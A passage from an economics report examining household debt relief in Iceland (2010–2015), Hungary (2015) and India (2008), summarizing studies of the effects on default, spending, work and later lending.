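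That estimate is much less certain than the comparison between states. It depends on wages and prices adjusting slowly, since otherwise extra spending would mostly raise prices. It also depends on the Federal Reserve having already cut interest rates to nearly zero, since in normal times the Fed could offset a rise in spending by raising rates. The estimate covers only relief during the recession, not any cut in credit supply that generous rules may cause in ordinary years.

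Ganong and Noel found that HAMP's debt forgiveness had almost no effect on spending. This is compatible with an effect on jobs this large, because bankruptcy and HAMP forgiveness affected households' cash differently. A bankrupt family immediately stops paying its credit card bills, and creditors can no longer take part of its wages. A family that owed $67,000 less on its mortgage still made the same payment the next month. It did not spend more or default less in the years studied, so the forgiveness could do little for its neighbors. The local benefits of HAMP more likely came from lower payments, which both versions of the program provided.

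## Iceland's mortgage write-downs, 2010 to 2015

After the 2008 crisis, Iceland cut mortgage debt for whole classes of borrowers, which the United States chose not to do. A court ruling in 2010 more than halved one kind of loan, and a 2014 law reduced another kind by about 13 percent. Neither measure required borrowers to be in financial difficulty. Foreign investors who had lent to Iceland's failed banks paid much of the cost.

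### How the collapse raised household debts

Iceland's three big banks had assets worth about nine times the country's GDP when they failed within a week in October 2008. The currency, the krona (ISK), lost about half its value, which made imports more expensive. Inflation peaked at about 19 percent in January 2009. Unemployment rose by 8.5 percentage points, real wages fell by 13.5 percent and inflation-adjusted house prices fell by a third, according to *Household debt, restructuring and risks*, a set of slides by central bank economist Hauksson (2015).

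Inflation made most Icelandic household debts larger instead of easier to repay. About 80 percent of the total was indexed, meaning that the lender raised the principal in line with consumer prices. Prices rose 18.1 percent in 2008 and 7.5 percent in 2009, so a family that owed ISK 20 million at the end of 2007 owed this much two years later, leaving aside its repayments:

ISK 20 million × 1.181 × 1.075 ≈ ISK 25.4 million

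A smaller group, between 9 and 13 percent of households, had loans tied to foreign currencies, as many Hungarians did before their government's 2015 relief. When the krona halved in value, these debts doubled in krona. Few borrowers had expected this, because the krona had been rising for years and their balances had been shrinking.

Both kinds of contract worked much like the American gold clauses, but Congress cancelled those clauses before most borrowers had to pay the extra amount. Icelanders carried the extra debt for two to seven years before it was removed.

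### Lower payments and early pension withdrawals

One of the first measures, a 2008 law, let homeowners with indexed mortgages pay less each month. The lender recorded the difference in a deferral account, and the homeowner still owed it. Households used this option for more than half of all indexed loans. By Hauksson's figures, it lowered payments by up to 16 percent in mid-2010 but by only 2 percent in 2015.

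The government also let people withdraw private pension savings early. They took out about ISK 103 billion, or 6 percent of GDP, which raised households' disposable income by about 2 percent in the first years after the crisis. Income tax on the withdrawals improved the government's budget. But people were spending their own retirement savings, and anyone without such savings got nothing. Larger tax rebates on mortgage interest helped many more households, and a special rebate for 2011 and 2012 had 65,500 recipients.

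### The court ruling and the 110 percent cap

A 2001 law allowed Icelanders to borrow in foreign currencies, but not to take loans in krona whose balance followed the exchange rate. Banks made these krona loans anyway for years. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled them illegal, and lenders had to recalculate them. Lenders wrote off ISK 149 billion by the end of 2012 and expected to write off another ISK 39 billion in 2013, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Reduction of the Principal of Housing Mortgages* (2013), a report by a government expert group.

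In January 2011 lenders agreed with the government to reduce mortgages to 110 percent of the home's value. Write-offs above ISK 4 million for an individual, or ISK 7 million for a couple or single parent, required a detailed check of the borrower's finances. The average write-off was about ISK 3.9 million, but owners still owed more than their homes were worth, as did the Americans whose loans HAMP cut to 115 percent of the home's value.

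Programs that assessed each household individually helped far fewer people. One scheme matched debts to a family's ability to pay for three years and then cancelled the rest, but only 824 households had completed agreements. The Debtors' Ombudsman, a public office that negotiated with creditors, had arranged relief in 2,736 cases by the end of 2012.

| Write-down | Households | Amount | Share of GDP |
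|---|---|---|---|
| Currency-linked loans, from 2010 | 9 to 13 percent of all households had such loans | ISK 188 billion | 11 percent |
| Cap at 110 percent of home value, from 2011 | 11,737 | ISK 46 billion | 3 percent |
| Indexed mortgages, 2014 to 2016 | 56,979 | ISK 79 billion | 4 percent |

### The cut in indexed mortgages

The court ruling was a windfall that rewarded people who had taken more risk, as *The Effect of a Financial Crisis on Household Finances* (Hall, Scheving and Zoega, 2021) points out. People with the safer indexed loans resented this and wanted similar treatment. The Progressive Party promised them a "debt correction", more than doubled its share of the vote in the 2013 election and formed a government with the Independence Party.

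Parliament passed the law in May 2014. The government intended to undo the part of the 2008 and 2009 indexation that borrowers could not have foreseen. A household received about 13 percent of what it had owed in August 2010, up to ISK 4 million and minus any earlier relief. The family in the example above would have received about ISK 3.3 million. The average amount was ISK 1.4 million, or roughly €9,500.

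Households had to apply to the tax authorities, but 89 percent of those eligible applied and received relief. The authorities already had most of the information they needed and did not have to assess hardship. Most households had their loans reduced within about a year of the application deadline, much faster than under HAMP in the United States, although the Icelandic government took six years to decide on the measure.

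The government advertised more relief than the state funded. The Ministry of Finance and Economic Affairs' *Debt Relief Will Reach 100,000 Households* (2014) gave a total of ISK 150 billion and said the average mortgage could fall by about 20 percent. Almost half of that total was people's own pension savings, which they could now put toward their mortgages tax-free. Hauksson put the state's share of this part at 40 percent, in lost tax.

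### Foreign creditors and capital controls

The government could reduce mortgages without bankrupting the banks because the banks had already failed. In October 2008 the authorities moved each bank's domestic loans and deposits into a new bank and left the foreign business, and most of the debts to investors, in the old one. Independent valuers expected loans to households and small companies to bring in only 60 to 69 percent of face value, according to *The banking crisis in Iceland*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements. A new bank that received a loan of ISK 10 million at a value of ISK 6.5 million could forgive ISK 3 million without recording a loss.

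The old banks' creditors therefore took the loss first. Depositors recovered everything because the government moved them ahead of other creditors. Ordinary creditors, mostly holders of the banks' bonds, got back 29 percent on average. By the end of 2014 foreigners held 94 percent of the claims on the old banks, and some were funds that had bought the bonds cheaply after the collapse.

To pay for the 2014 write-down, the government taxed what remained of the old banks, known as their estates. The tax raised about 3 percent of GDP, and compensating lenders cost 3.7 percent, according to *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017). Politicians could easily defend the tax because most of those paying it could not vote in Iceland.

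The creditors also could not take their money out of Iceland, because the government had restricted transfers abroad since November 2008 and refused to let the failed banks' estates pay out their assets. In 2015 it offered to allow the payouts if the estates handed over part of their assets, and threatened a heavy tax if they didn't. The estates gave up assets worth about 18 percent of GDP, a separate payment several times larger than the cost of the mortgage relief.

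Icelanders bore some of the cost. The state-owned Housing Financing Fund held about half of all mortgages, and the government spent 3 percent of GDP covering its losses. Spending the money from the estates also had a cost, because the government could have used it to pay down public debt or support people without work.

Few countries could fund mortgage relief this way. In a larger economy, most bank creditors are likely to be domestic savers, pension funds and other banks, so a tax on them would take money from the same public that gets the relief. Iceland's banks were also so large relative to the country that a low tax rate on their estates raised a lot of money. The capital controls were unusually easy to enforce because the central bank handled every payment into and out of the country in the first months. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues doubt that a larger, better-connected economy could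 do the same. A country whose banks are still solvent would have to make them fail first or compensate them from ordinary taxes.

### Who gained

Hall and colleagues used the tax returns of every Icelandic taxpayer to trace who lost wealth in the crisis. Families with children lost the largest share, especially those with parents aged 24 to 45, because they had recently bought homes with large loans. High earners' debt rose the most relative to their income.

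Relief in proportion to debt therefore reached many of the people with the biggest losses, but it also gave more money to people with higher incomes. Only 17 percent of the lowest-earning tenth of taxpayers had housing debt, compared with 58 percent of the top tenth, according to the Ministry of Finance and Economic Affairs' report to parliament, *Skýrsla fjármála- og efnahagsráðherra um niðurfærslu verðtryggðra fasteignalána*. The ministry knew in advance that higher earners would receive more on average.

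Public criticism centered on relief for the rich. About a quarter of the households that paid Iceland's wealth tax had their mortgages cut, by ISK 1.2 million on average, according to Iceland Monitor's *Wealthiest get ISK 1.5M in mortgage cuts* (2015). These cuts cost ISK 1.5 billion, only about 2 percent of the program. The larger inequality was between homeowners and tenants, who got nothing however much they had lost.

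The Prime Minister's Office's *Improved equity and debt position of 56,000 households* (2014) reports that only about 2,500 households went from having no equity to having some. Nearly all the others already had equity or still owed more than their homes were worth. The government nonetheless stressed that the relief mattered most to people with below-average incomes who had been under 40 at the time of the collapse, which may be true relative to their incomes.

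### What households did with the relief

The best study of the 2014 write-down, *Mortgage Relief and Household Saving* (Ólafsson, Stefánsson and Zoega, 2024), used nationwide tax records to follow about 147,000 people aged 30 to 70 from 2010 to 2019. Some 70,000 had their mortgages reduced. The other 77,000, the control group, received no relief because they had no indexed mortgage in 2008 or 2009. Some had already repaid their mortgage, and others bought their first home later or did not own one.

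Tax records don't list spending, so the researchers calculated it as each household's after-tax income minus the increase in its net wealth, excluding changes unrelated to saving, such as rising house prices and the write-down itself. They then compared how the two groups changed after 2015.

For each krona forgiven, people's mortgage costs fell by 0.06 krona, they repaid 0.12 krona more of their debt, and they consumed 0.13 krona less. The average person in the group that received relief had ISK 900,000 forgiven, which implies about ISK 108,000 (€730) of extra repayment a year. Lower mortgage costs covered about half of that. People with large mortgages relative to their homes, high incomes and little money in the bank increased their repayments most.

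The fall in consumption is less certain than the rise in repayments. Consumption dropped in 2015, but over the whole period the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The group that received relief also bought slightly more cars. The safest conclusion is that the write-down did not raise total spending. In a more optimistic central bank estimate made beforehand, Hauksson expected the two mortgage measures together, worth ISK 142 billion, to raise consumption permanently by nearly ISK 7 billion a year, or about 5 aurar per krona (100 aurar make a krona).

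About 80 percent of the relieved group were married or living with a partner, compared with 52 percent of the control group, and the relieved group's mortgages were more than twice as large. Anything else that affected people with large mortgages after 2015 could therefore distort the comparison. But the pattern was similar when Ólafsson and colleagues limited the control group to people who had owned a home in 2008 or 2009. They also checked that the extra repayments did not come from the pension scheme. In a 2021 survey of 946 people, nearly 40 percent said their main response had been to repay more of their mortgage, although they were recalling a decision from six years earlier.

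American homeowners in Ganong and Noel's study also spent nothing extra when lenders forgave their principal, but their monthly payments had not changed, whereas payments in Iceland fell immediately. The reduction was small, at about ISK 54,000 a year for the average person. Ólafsson and colleagues conclude that there was no real need for relief by 2015, when wages had caught up with prices and the central bank expected unemployment of 4 percent. People with secure jobs saved the money, which is weak evidence of what people who had just lost their jobs would do.

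The write-downs of 2010 to 2012 were better timed to test this, but the evidence on them is weaker. Analytica, a consultancy working for the 2013 expert group, used tax data to compare write-downs with estimated household spending. It found no major effect on consumption but a considerable effect on the value of housing people owned. Analytica had no clear control group, so its result supports the later study but doesn't settle the question.

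According to the expert group's report, Finland, Norway and Sweden did very little to reduce household debts directly during their banking crises in the 1990s. They relied instead on lower interest rates and generous unemployment benefits, which let most people without work keep paying their loans.

### Did the write-downs drive the recovery?

Iceland's GDP fell by about 10 percent, a moderate loss for such a large banking failure, and employment recovered faster than in most rich countries. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues think quick debt reduction may help explain this. Because the new banks had taken over loans at a discount, they could reduce debts instead of lending more to insolvent customers to hide losses. Household debt fell from 126 percent of GDP in early 2009 to about 90 percent at the end of 2014. The researchers attribute roughly 60 percent of the reduction to the court ruling,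 20 percent to the early measures and 20 percent to the cut in indexed mortgages. They did not estimate how many jobs the write-downs saved.

The timing of the household write-downs weakens the claim that they drove the recovery. The recovery began in the summer of 2010, when lenders had recalculated few of the currency-linked loans and had not yet agreed to the 110 percent cap. The cut in indexed mortgages came more than four years later.

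The fall in the krona is a more likely cause of Iceland's recovery than the write-downs. It made Icelandic exports and holidays cheap, and a trade and payments deficit that had reached 24 percent of GDP in 2006 became a surplus averaging 6 percent after 2008. Tourism, including air travel, eventually provided about 40 percent of exports. A marketing campaign helped, and the attention that the 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption drew to the country may have helped too. Capital controls stopped the krona's fall within a few months, and together with the devaluation they may have allowed easier credit than was possible in the euro area.

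The devaluation that helped exporters also raised household debts, so debt relief may have made the devaluation's side effects easier to bear. Debt relief for companies may have done more for jobs than relief for households. Companies' equity rose from about 12 percent of assets in 2008 to over 40 percent in 2015, which left them better able to invest and keep staff.

The most direct estimate in favor of the write-downs comes from *House of Debt Jubilee*, Gao's 2021 undergraduate thesis at Princeton. Gao compared Iceland with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble Iceland before the policy began, and took the gap that opened afterward as the policy's effect. Gao dated the jubilee to 2011 and found that within about five years unemployment was 2 percentage points lower in Iceland than in the synthetic control.

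This method can't separate the effect of the write-downs from that of other conditions specific to Iceland after 2011, including the tourism boom and the capital controls. Gao also describes the policy as the 110 percent cap and puts its cost at $16 billion, or over 10 percent of GDP, but the cap wrote off about 3 percent of GDP, and $16 billion was close to Iceland's entire GDP.

Analytica forecast much smaller effects from the 2014 package. It expected the ISK 150 billion of mortgage reductions, about 9 percent of GDP, to lower unemployment by 0.1 percentage points and raise annual growth by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Analytica was consulting for a government that wanted to promote the policy, so it had little reason to understate the benefits. The earlier write-downs, which reached households while many more people were out of work, could still have had a larger effect.

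## Hungary's foreign-currency loan relief of 2015

Many Hungarian families, like some Icelandic ones, had home loans tied to foreign currencies, and Hungary's supreme court also ruled against the lenders. It objected to charges that banks had added but mostly left exchange-rate losses with borrowers, whereas Icelandic judges rejected the currency link itself. In the spring of 2015 banks had to refund those charges, which cut the debt on more than 850,000 housing loans by 13.7 percent on average. The relief had a sharp cut-off date, so economists could measure its effects on default and, more unusually, on work.

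### Loans in Swiss francs

Before the crisis of September 2008, 66 percent of Hungarian household debt was in foreign currency, mainly Swiss francs. Families received and repaid forints (HUF), but the bank calculated the debt in francs and charged less interest than on a forint loan. Gyöngyösi and Verner (2024), in *Household Debt Relief and the Debt Laffer Curve*, attribute the boom in these loans partly to the government's unexpected end to subsidies for forint loans in late 2003 and to competition for customers among foreign-owned banks. They also point to Hungary's entry into the European Union in 2004, when many people expected it to adopt the euro within several years.

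The forint then fell, and by 2014 a franc cost about 64 percent more than before the crisis. This raised the forint value of franc debts by the same proportion. Even after repayments, the average borrower owed 30 percent more than the original loan. Almost 20 percent of foreign-currency housing loans were in default, while the rate for forint loans never rose above 8 percent.

Gyöngyösi, Rariga and Verner (2025) found in *The Foreign Currency Fisher Channel* that borrowers who kept paying cut their spending by about one forint for every extra forint of loan payments. These cuts also hurt people without foreign-currency loans. Verner and Gyöngyösi (2020) found in *Household Debt Revaluation and the Real Economy* that local recessions were deeper where more households had foreign-currency debt, with job losses concentrated at companies that did not export.

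When borrowers defaulted, lenders could pursue them for everything they owed and could usually take 33 percent of their wages, or up to 50 percent in some cases. Hungary had no personal bankruptcy law until 2015.

### A refund that worked like a jubilee

In June 2014, Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, held in *The operative part of uniformity decision no. 2/2014 PJE* that borrowers generally had to bear the exchange-rate risk if the bank had explained it clearly, because they had accepted it in return for lower interest. But the court found two other practices unfair. Banks paid out loans at one exchange rate and collected repayments at a less favorable one, without providing any service for the difference. They had also raised interest and fees under clauses too vague for customers to check.

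Parliament passed three laws to spare the courts large numbers of individual lawsuits. The European Court of Human Rights' *Merkantil Car Zrt. and Others v. Hungary* (2018) explains how they worked together. One law presumed that clauses allowing banks to raise charges were unfair unless the bank proved otherwise in court. Another required banks to calculate what they had overcharged and settle with each customer. The last converted foreign-currency loans into forints.

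Banks treated the overcharges as early repayments, which paid off penalties and fees first and then reduced the principal. People who had already repaid their loans got cash. This was in effect a debt jubilee, although the law called it a refund, and borrowers did not have to prove hardship. The cut was larger at banks that had overcharged more, and for borrowers who had kept up their payments. A family with average figures that had borrowed HUF 10 million went from owing HUF 13 million to about HUF 11.2 million.

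The conversion used the exchange rate of November 2014. Borrowers were lucky with the timing, because in January 2015 Switzerland stopped holding down the value of the franc, which jumped. The *Financial Stability Report* (2015) of the Magyar Nemzeti Bank, Hungary's central bank, estimated that households' payments could have risen by more than 50 percent without the conversion. With the refund and lower interest rates, payments fell by 20 to 25 percent on average.

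Banks bore the cost, crediting or paying HUF 734 billion to customers with foreign-currency loans, according to the Hungarian Banking Association (2016). The sector lost HUF 541 billion after tax in 2014, when it had to set aside money for the compensation, as the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungarian banking sector finishes 2015 just under break-even* reported. The OTP group, which said it had to reimburse more than HUF 142 billion, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the law applied retroactively. It also argued that payments had risen mostly because of the exchange rate, not its charges. The court rejected the complaint, noting that EU law had already banned unfair terms when banks made these loans and that borrowers' lawsuits would probably have reached the same result more slowly.

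This legal basis would be hard to use elsewhere, since a lender that has not overcharged anyone has nothing to refund. Litigation also continued as borrowers challenged the exchange-rate clause itself, including in a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018). Under the Curia of Hungary's *The operative part of uniformity decision no. 10/2025 JPE* (2025), if that clause makes a whole loan contract invalid, judges can no longer use the 2014 law to restore the contract unless the borrower asks.

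### The effect on default

Gyöngyösi and Verner measured the effect of the relief on default in three ways. Two rely on the rule that only loans made on or after May 1, 2004, the day Hungary joined the EU, qualified for the refund. Families who borrowed in April 2004 were much like those who borrowed in May, and neither group could have known that the date would matter eleven years later.

One analysis used a regression discontinuity design, the kind of cut-off comparison that Ganong and Noel made in their study of HAMP. It covered loans made within 103 days of May 1, 2004, with 2,886 eligible borrowers and 649 ineligible ones. At the cut-off, the relief reduced debt by about 19 percent and monthly payments by about 17.5 percent. Default fell by 6.5 percentage points within months, and the difference was still 5.8 points a year later.

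The researchers also followed loans made between January and August 2004, using a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in default rates for eligible and ineligible loans from 2013 to 2018. The two rates moved together for two years before the relief. Afterward, the rate for eligible loans fell by about 6.5 percentage points more, roughly a third of its earlier level of 18 percent, and it stayed lower until the data end. Slightly more than half of the fall came from borrowers who had been paying and did not go on to default. The rest came from borrowers already in default, about a fifth of whom returned to good standing at once because the refund paid off their arrears. Most of those who recovered this way kept paying.

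For the third comparison, Gyöngyösi and Verner used all housing loans made from 2000 to 2010, including forint loans, and compared borrowers by the size of their debt cut. A 20 percent cut lowered default by only 3.2 percentage points, about half the effect estimated from the cut-off date. They think this estimate may be too low because borrowers with the best payment records received the largest cuts and were the least likely to default anyway. Three points is probably safest to treat as the low end for a cut of this size, and their headline range of 5 to 6.5 points as the effect on people who borrowed around 2004.

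Hungarian borrowers' monthly payments fell almost as much as their debt, so none of the three methods separates the effect of owing less from the effect of paying less each month. The results are therefore compatible with the finding that HAMP's principal forgiveness, which left payments unchanged, did not reduce default.

In the full sample, the effect of relief on default grew with how much borrowers still owed relative to their original loan, up to about the 80th percentile, and then weakened. People with small remaining debts were unlikely to default with or without relief. Those with very large debts often still could not manage the loan after a cut of 14 or 20 percent. Relief made the most difference to people between these groups, who were close to stopping or resuming payment.

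### The effect on income and work

The researchers matched loan records to pension contributions, which show what each person earned from 2013 to 2017. They had too few borrowers near the cut-off date to detect a modest change in income, so for this part of the study they compared people by the size of their debt cut.

A 20 percent cut in debt raised income by about 0.8 percent after two years, or HUF 1,600 a month for someone earning HUF 200,000. Most of the gain came from work. The same cut lowered the risk of unemployment by about 0.04 percentage points, or four people in every 10,000. This effect is statistically significant but too small to make much difference to a country's unemployment rate.

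The income gains were concentrated in the third and fourth fifths of borrowers, ranked from least to most indebted. Incomes in these groups rose by an average of 0.8 percent over the period after the relief, four times the average for all borrowers. The least indebted fifth gained almost nothing, and the gain for the most indebted fifth was small and uncertain.

Gyöngyösi and Verner attribute this to debt overhang, which in Hungary worked through wage deductions. If a worker in default earned an extra HUF 30,000 and the lender took a third, she kept HUF 20,000. She might also change jobs or stop working to escape the deduction. Relief that brought her out of default ended the deduction, so she kept all of any extra pay. Relief did not change this incentive for workers who had never defaulted, since they already kept all their pay. It was also unlikely to change it for workers with extreme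 debts, who were likely to stay in default and keep losing a third.

The explanation is plausible, but Gyöngyösi and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the earlier jump in debts had only a limited effect on how much borrowers worked overall. There is therefore little reason to expect a modest debt cut to have changed their work much either.

### When a lender gains by forgiving debt

The Debt Laffer Curve shows how much a lender can expect to collect at each level of debt. Its name comes from the Laffer curve in taxation, the idea that raising a tax rate beyond some point brings in less revenue. For a loan of size D, with a chance of default p and a share L that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, the expected value is roughly:

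D × (1 − p × L)

Cutting D costs the lender money directly, but it can also lower p. Suppose a bank has 100 loans of HUF 10 million each and collects only HUF 4 million from each borrower who defaults. It then cuts every loan to HUF 9 million:

| Borrowers | Defaults before | Collected before | Defaults after | Collected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily indebted | 60 | HUF 640 million | 50 | HUF 650 million |
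| Lightly indebted | 5 | HUF 970 million | 4 | HUF 880 million |

The bank writes off HUF 100 million in both cases. With the heavily indebted group, it still gains HUF 10 million overall, because ten more families pay HUF 9 million each instead of HUF 4 million. With the other group, it loses HUF 90 million, because nearly all of those families would have paid in full without the relief.

Gyöngyösi and Verner combined their estimates of default with banks' own estimates of their losses to calculate what debt cuts cost lenders. For 5 to 8 percent of borrowers, a cut cost the lender nothing or left it better off. For 8 to 13 percent, including that first group, it cost less than a fifth of the amount forgiven, and for most borrowers it cost close to the full amount. These estimates cover only loans made around the 2004 cut-off. The researchers expect lenders to gain more often on later loans,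 whose borrowers had repaid less before the forint fell.

Banks rarely make such cuts voluntarily, because the gain per loan is small and the cuts risk moral hazard. A bank also has to identify the right borrowers, mostly people already in default with high but not extreme debts. A jubilee for everyone avoids that task but also forgives debts that people would have repaid.

The Hungarian banks most exposed to the 2015 relief shrank afterward, even outside housing, although they soon restored their capital. A 2011 measure had a clearer effect on credit supply. It let people repay foreign-currency mortgages in full at a favorable exchange rate, which mainly helped those wealthy enough to do so. Lóránth, Oláh and Schindele (2025) found in *Inefficient Debt Relief* that banks with many such mortgages cut household lending by 19 percent, while banks with few expanded it by 40 percent. At the exposed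 banks, approvals fell most for low-income applicants.

### Why borrowers did not take on more debt

Through 2019, people who got the refund were no more likely to take out new loans than those who narrowly missed the cut-off date. Gyöngyösi and Verner suggest that borrowers saw the relief as a one-off because it rested on a court ruling. Where governments forgive debts repeatedly, as in India, researchers have found more signs of moral hazard.

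The comparison could miss one kind of moral hazard. If the relief had made all Hungarians expect future bailouts, both groups would have borrowed more and the difference between them would still be zero. Borrowing was also harder by then because the central bank had introduced new limits to prevent excessive borrowing as it phased out foreign-currency loans, according to Kolozsi's *Consolidation and Legacy of Foreign Currency Household Lending*.

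### People whose occupation has disappeared

Hungary's economy was recovering when the relief arrived. Unemployment had fallen from 11.2 percent in 2010 to 7.7 percent in 2014, and output had passed its earlier peak, so people whom the relief gave more reason to earn could find work. People whose occupation has disappeared may want to work just as much but find no employer who needs their skills. Debt relief cannot solve that problem, and people without work have no wages for a lender to take.

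Hungary's relief could matter more to someone who can only find a worse-paid job. Suppose a laid-off worker in default gets HUF 100,000 a month in benefits that creditors cannot take, and the best job on offer pays HUF 180,000. If the lender takes a third of the wage, the worker keeps HUF 120,000 and gains only HUF 20,000 by taking the job. Without the deduction, the gain is HUF 80,000. But the relief would have this effect only if it were large enough to end the default, and a 14 percent cut often was not.

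Danish evidence suggests that larger relief can bring people back to work. Courts in Denmark can cancel the debts of heavily indebted individuals, and some court officials admit more applicants than others. In *The Long-Run Effects of Individual Debt Relief*, Bruze, Hilsløv and Maibom (2024) compared applicants randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient officials. They found that relief led to large gains in earnings that lasted more than 25 years, and two-thirds of the gain came from people moving into employment. But these applicants had extensive debts, had gone through a court and were looking for work in an ordinary job market.

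The terms of relief also affect whether people look for work. Beuschlein (2025), in *Designing Debt Restructuring*, found that the risk of steep increases in required payments as income rises discouraged unemployed participants in repayment plans from seeking jobs. A program that cut payments for laid-off workers and raised them again as soon as they found work could recreate the debt overhang it was meant to remove.

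## India's farm loan waiver of 2008

Hungarians did not borrow more after their one-off refund of 2015, but Indian farmers have had more reason to expect further relief. The central government cancelled farm debts nationwide in 1990 and 2008, and many state governments have cancelled them since. Studies of the 2008 waiver provide the main evidence on how a jubilee affects later repayment and lending.

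Finance minister P. Chidambaram announced the waiver on February 29, 2008, in his last budget before a general election (Rediff, *Farmers' debt to be waived!*, 2008). Suicides among indebted farmers had become a national concern. The announcement came as a surprise because a government committee had proposed a new fund to lend to farmers but had not recommended a waiver (Mukherjee, Subramanian and Tantri, *Borrowers' Distress and Debt Relief*, 2018).

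### Who qualified and who paid

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, set out the rules in its circular *Agricultural Debt Waiver and Debt Relief Scheme, 2008* (2008). The scheme covered farm loans that banks and cooperatives had made between March 1997 and March 2007, if the loans were overdue on December 31, 2007 and still unpaid at the end of February 2008. Farmers therefore could not qualify by defaulting after the announcement. They still owed any debts to moneylenders in full.

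The relief a farmer got depended on how much land they had. The estimates below come from a ministerial statement reproduced by TaxTMI (2008), with amounts in rupees (Rs).

| Land farmed | Relief | Farmers expected to benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hectares (5 acres) | The whole overdue amount | 30 million | Rs 505 billion |
| More than 2 hectares | 25 percent, if the farmer paid the other 75 percent | 10 million | Rs 98 billion |

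A farmer with 1.9 hectares who owed Rs 40,000 had the whole debt cancelled, while a neighbor with 2.1 hectares and the same debt had to repay Rs 30,000 to have the other Rs 10,000 cancelled. In drought-prone and other listed districts, larger farmers got at least Rs 20,000 off. Even so, the land limit shut out many farmers on dry land, according to *India's Loan Waiver Scheme*. Three hectares without irrigation can yield less than one hectare with it.

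Farmers did not have to prove hardship. Each bank branch drew up lists from its own records and had to post them on its notice board by June 30, 2008, four months after the announcement. The government then repaid the banks. The Reserve Bank of India's *Union Budget* circular required a bank's auditor to certify its claim and the bank to declare that it had given new loans to farmers who had received relief and asked to borrow again.

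Estimates of the number of households that benefited range from about 40 million to 60 million, and estimates of the cost from $14 billion to $17 billion. The average waiver was about $360, or 60 percent of a farm household's yearly income.

### Households on either side of the land limit

The World Bank economist Martin Kanz used the two-hectare limit to measure the effects of full cancellation (*What Does Debt Relief Do for Development*, Kanz 2016). His team interviewed 2,897 households in the state of Gujarat whose land was within half a hectare of the limit. Households just below and just above it were similar, except that those below had all their overdue debt cancelled and those above were offered a quarter off.

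A year later, households below the limit owed about Rs 25,000 less, or half the median household's annual income, according to Kanz's summary in the World Bank's *Exits from the Debt Trap*. The government had hoped they would use their freed land as security for new loans and invest more, but many took out no new loan. They spent less on farm inputs, which farmers usually buy on credit, and their productivity fell. They also relied more on informal lenders. Blattman (2011), in *What do Jubilees do*, quoted an early draft that put the fall in investment at up to 7 percent.

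Few of these families applied for new loans, so banks do not seem to have turned them away. Kanz offers two explanations. Many families were used to paying part of an old debt in exchange for a new loan, and the waiver ended that arrangement by closing their account. They also feared that being listed as defaulters would make it harder to borrow later. After the waiver, their investment depended more on their own income and wealth, as one would expect if they thought they could not borrow.

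Farmers do not seem to have understated their landholdings to qualify. Kanz obtained official land records for 2,064 of the households and found only 82 with more land than the bank had listed. But his study compares full relief with partial relief, so it can't show how either group would have fared without relief. Monsoon rainfall in the survey districts had also been above average in each of the three years before the waiver, so the families had not just suffered a disaster. The study therefore concerns people with old debts and is less informative about people whose income has suddenly collapsed.

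Kanz found no effect on consumption. Using national survey data, Mishra, Tantri and Thota (2017, *How does a debt waiver impact consumption and precautionary savings*) found a one-time rise in spending on basic food, minor durable goods and intoxicants, after which households saved more as a precaution. Either way, the effect on spending was small for a transfer worth more than half a year's income. As with the American mortgage write-downs that left payments unchanged, the reason is probably that the waiver freed little cash right away, since the farmers had already stopped paying these loans.

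### Lending and repayment across districts

Household surveys can't show what happened to borrowers in general. Giné and Kanz (2018), in *The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout*, compared districts across India from 2001 to 2012, using the fact that the waiver cancelled a much larger share of loans in some than in others.

Banks moved new lending away from the districts with the most cancelled debt. In districts with little cancelled debt, they made about $4 of new loans for every dollar written off, according to the World Economic Forum's *The economic effects of India's farm loan bailout* (2015), which summarizes the study. Unlike the Japanese brokers who refused to lend to samurai in 1789, the Indian banks had been compensated for the cancelled loans, but they still became more cautious where defaults had been common. The compensation covered only the old loans, so a bank that expected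 more farmers to stop paying would have to bear the risk on new ones.

Repayment then worsened faster in the districts with the most relief. Banks had not begun making riskier loans there, so the cause seems to have been a change in borrowers' behavior. Giné and Kanz found no gain in productivity, wages or consumption to offset the extra defaults.

The districts with the most relief also had the most bad loans to begin with, and they might have kept getting worse without a waiver. But that doesn't easily explain why defaults became more sensitive to the timing of elections after 2008. This change suggests that farmers were holding back payments because they thought a candidate might cancel their debts.

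### Farmers who could have paid

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the waiver affected farmers in real trouble differently from the rest. They collected records of one-year crop loans, each due in a single payment, from 14 branches of one bank in three large states. Farmers could get a waiver only if their loans fell due by the end of December 2007. The researchers compared farmers who defaulted within 30 days on either side of this cut-off and tracked the loans they took out after the waiver.

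The researchers classed farmers as distressed if they had made a successful crop insurance claim just before the waiver. A claim was a good sign that the crop had failed, and the payout did little to make up for the loss because it averaged less than 10 percent of the loan and often arrived late. As a check, the researchers also used local drought as a sign of distress.

| How the researchers identified distress | Change in later defaults, distressed farmers | Change in later defaults, other farmers |
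|---|---|---|
| Crop insurance claim | 9 points lower | 23 points higher |
| Local drought | 22 points lower | 20 points higher |

The figures are percentage-point differences between farmers who got the waiver and similar farmers who just missed it. Default here means failing to repay within the year, which happened on about 62 percent of the loans in the study.

Relief therefore improved repayment among people whom bad luck had pushed into default and worsened it among people who had defaulted for other reasons. Some in the second group could have paid and chose not to, while others had long-running money problems that the insurance records don't show. The study covers one bank, where about 90 percent of farmers borrowed again whether or not they had received a waiver, so it does not conflict with Kanz's finding that many Gujarati families stayed away. The opposite effects on the two groups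 help explain why studies that average over everyone have found so little benefit.

### Waiting for the next waiver

The prospect of a waiver can create moral hazard for a farmer who has just sold a good harvest. He has Rs 30,000 and owes the bank Rs 30,000. He can repay the loan and borrow Rs 30,000 for the next crop, or keep the money and use it for the next crop. Either way, he plants the same field and owes the bank roughly the same amount a year later. But if he kept the money, his loan is overdue, and a waiver like the one in 2008 would cancel it. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a waiver, keeping the money is worth Rs 3,000 to him, minus any penalty interest and the risk that the bank won't lend to him again.

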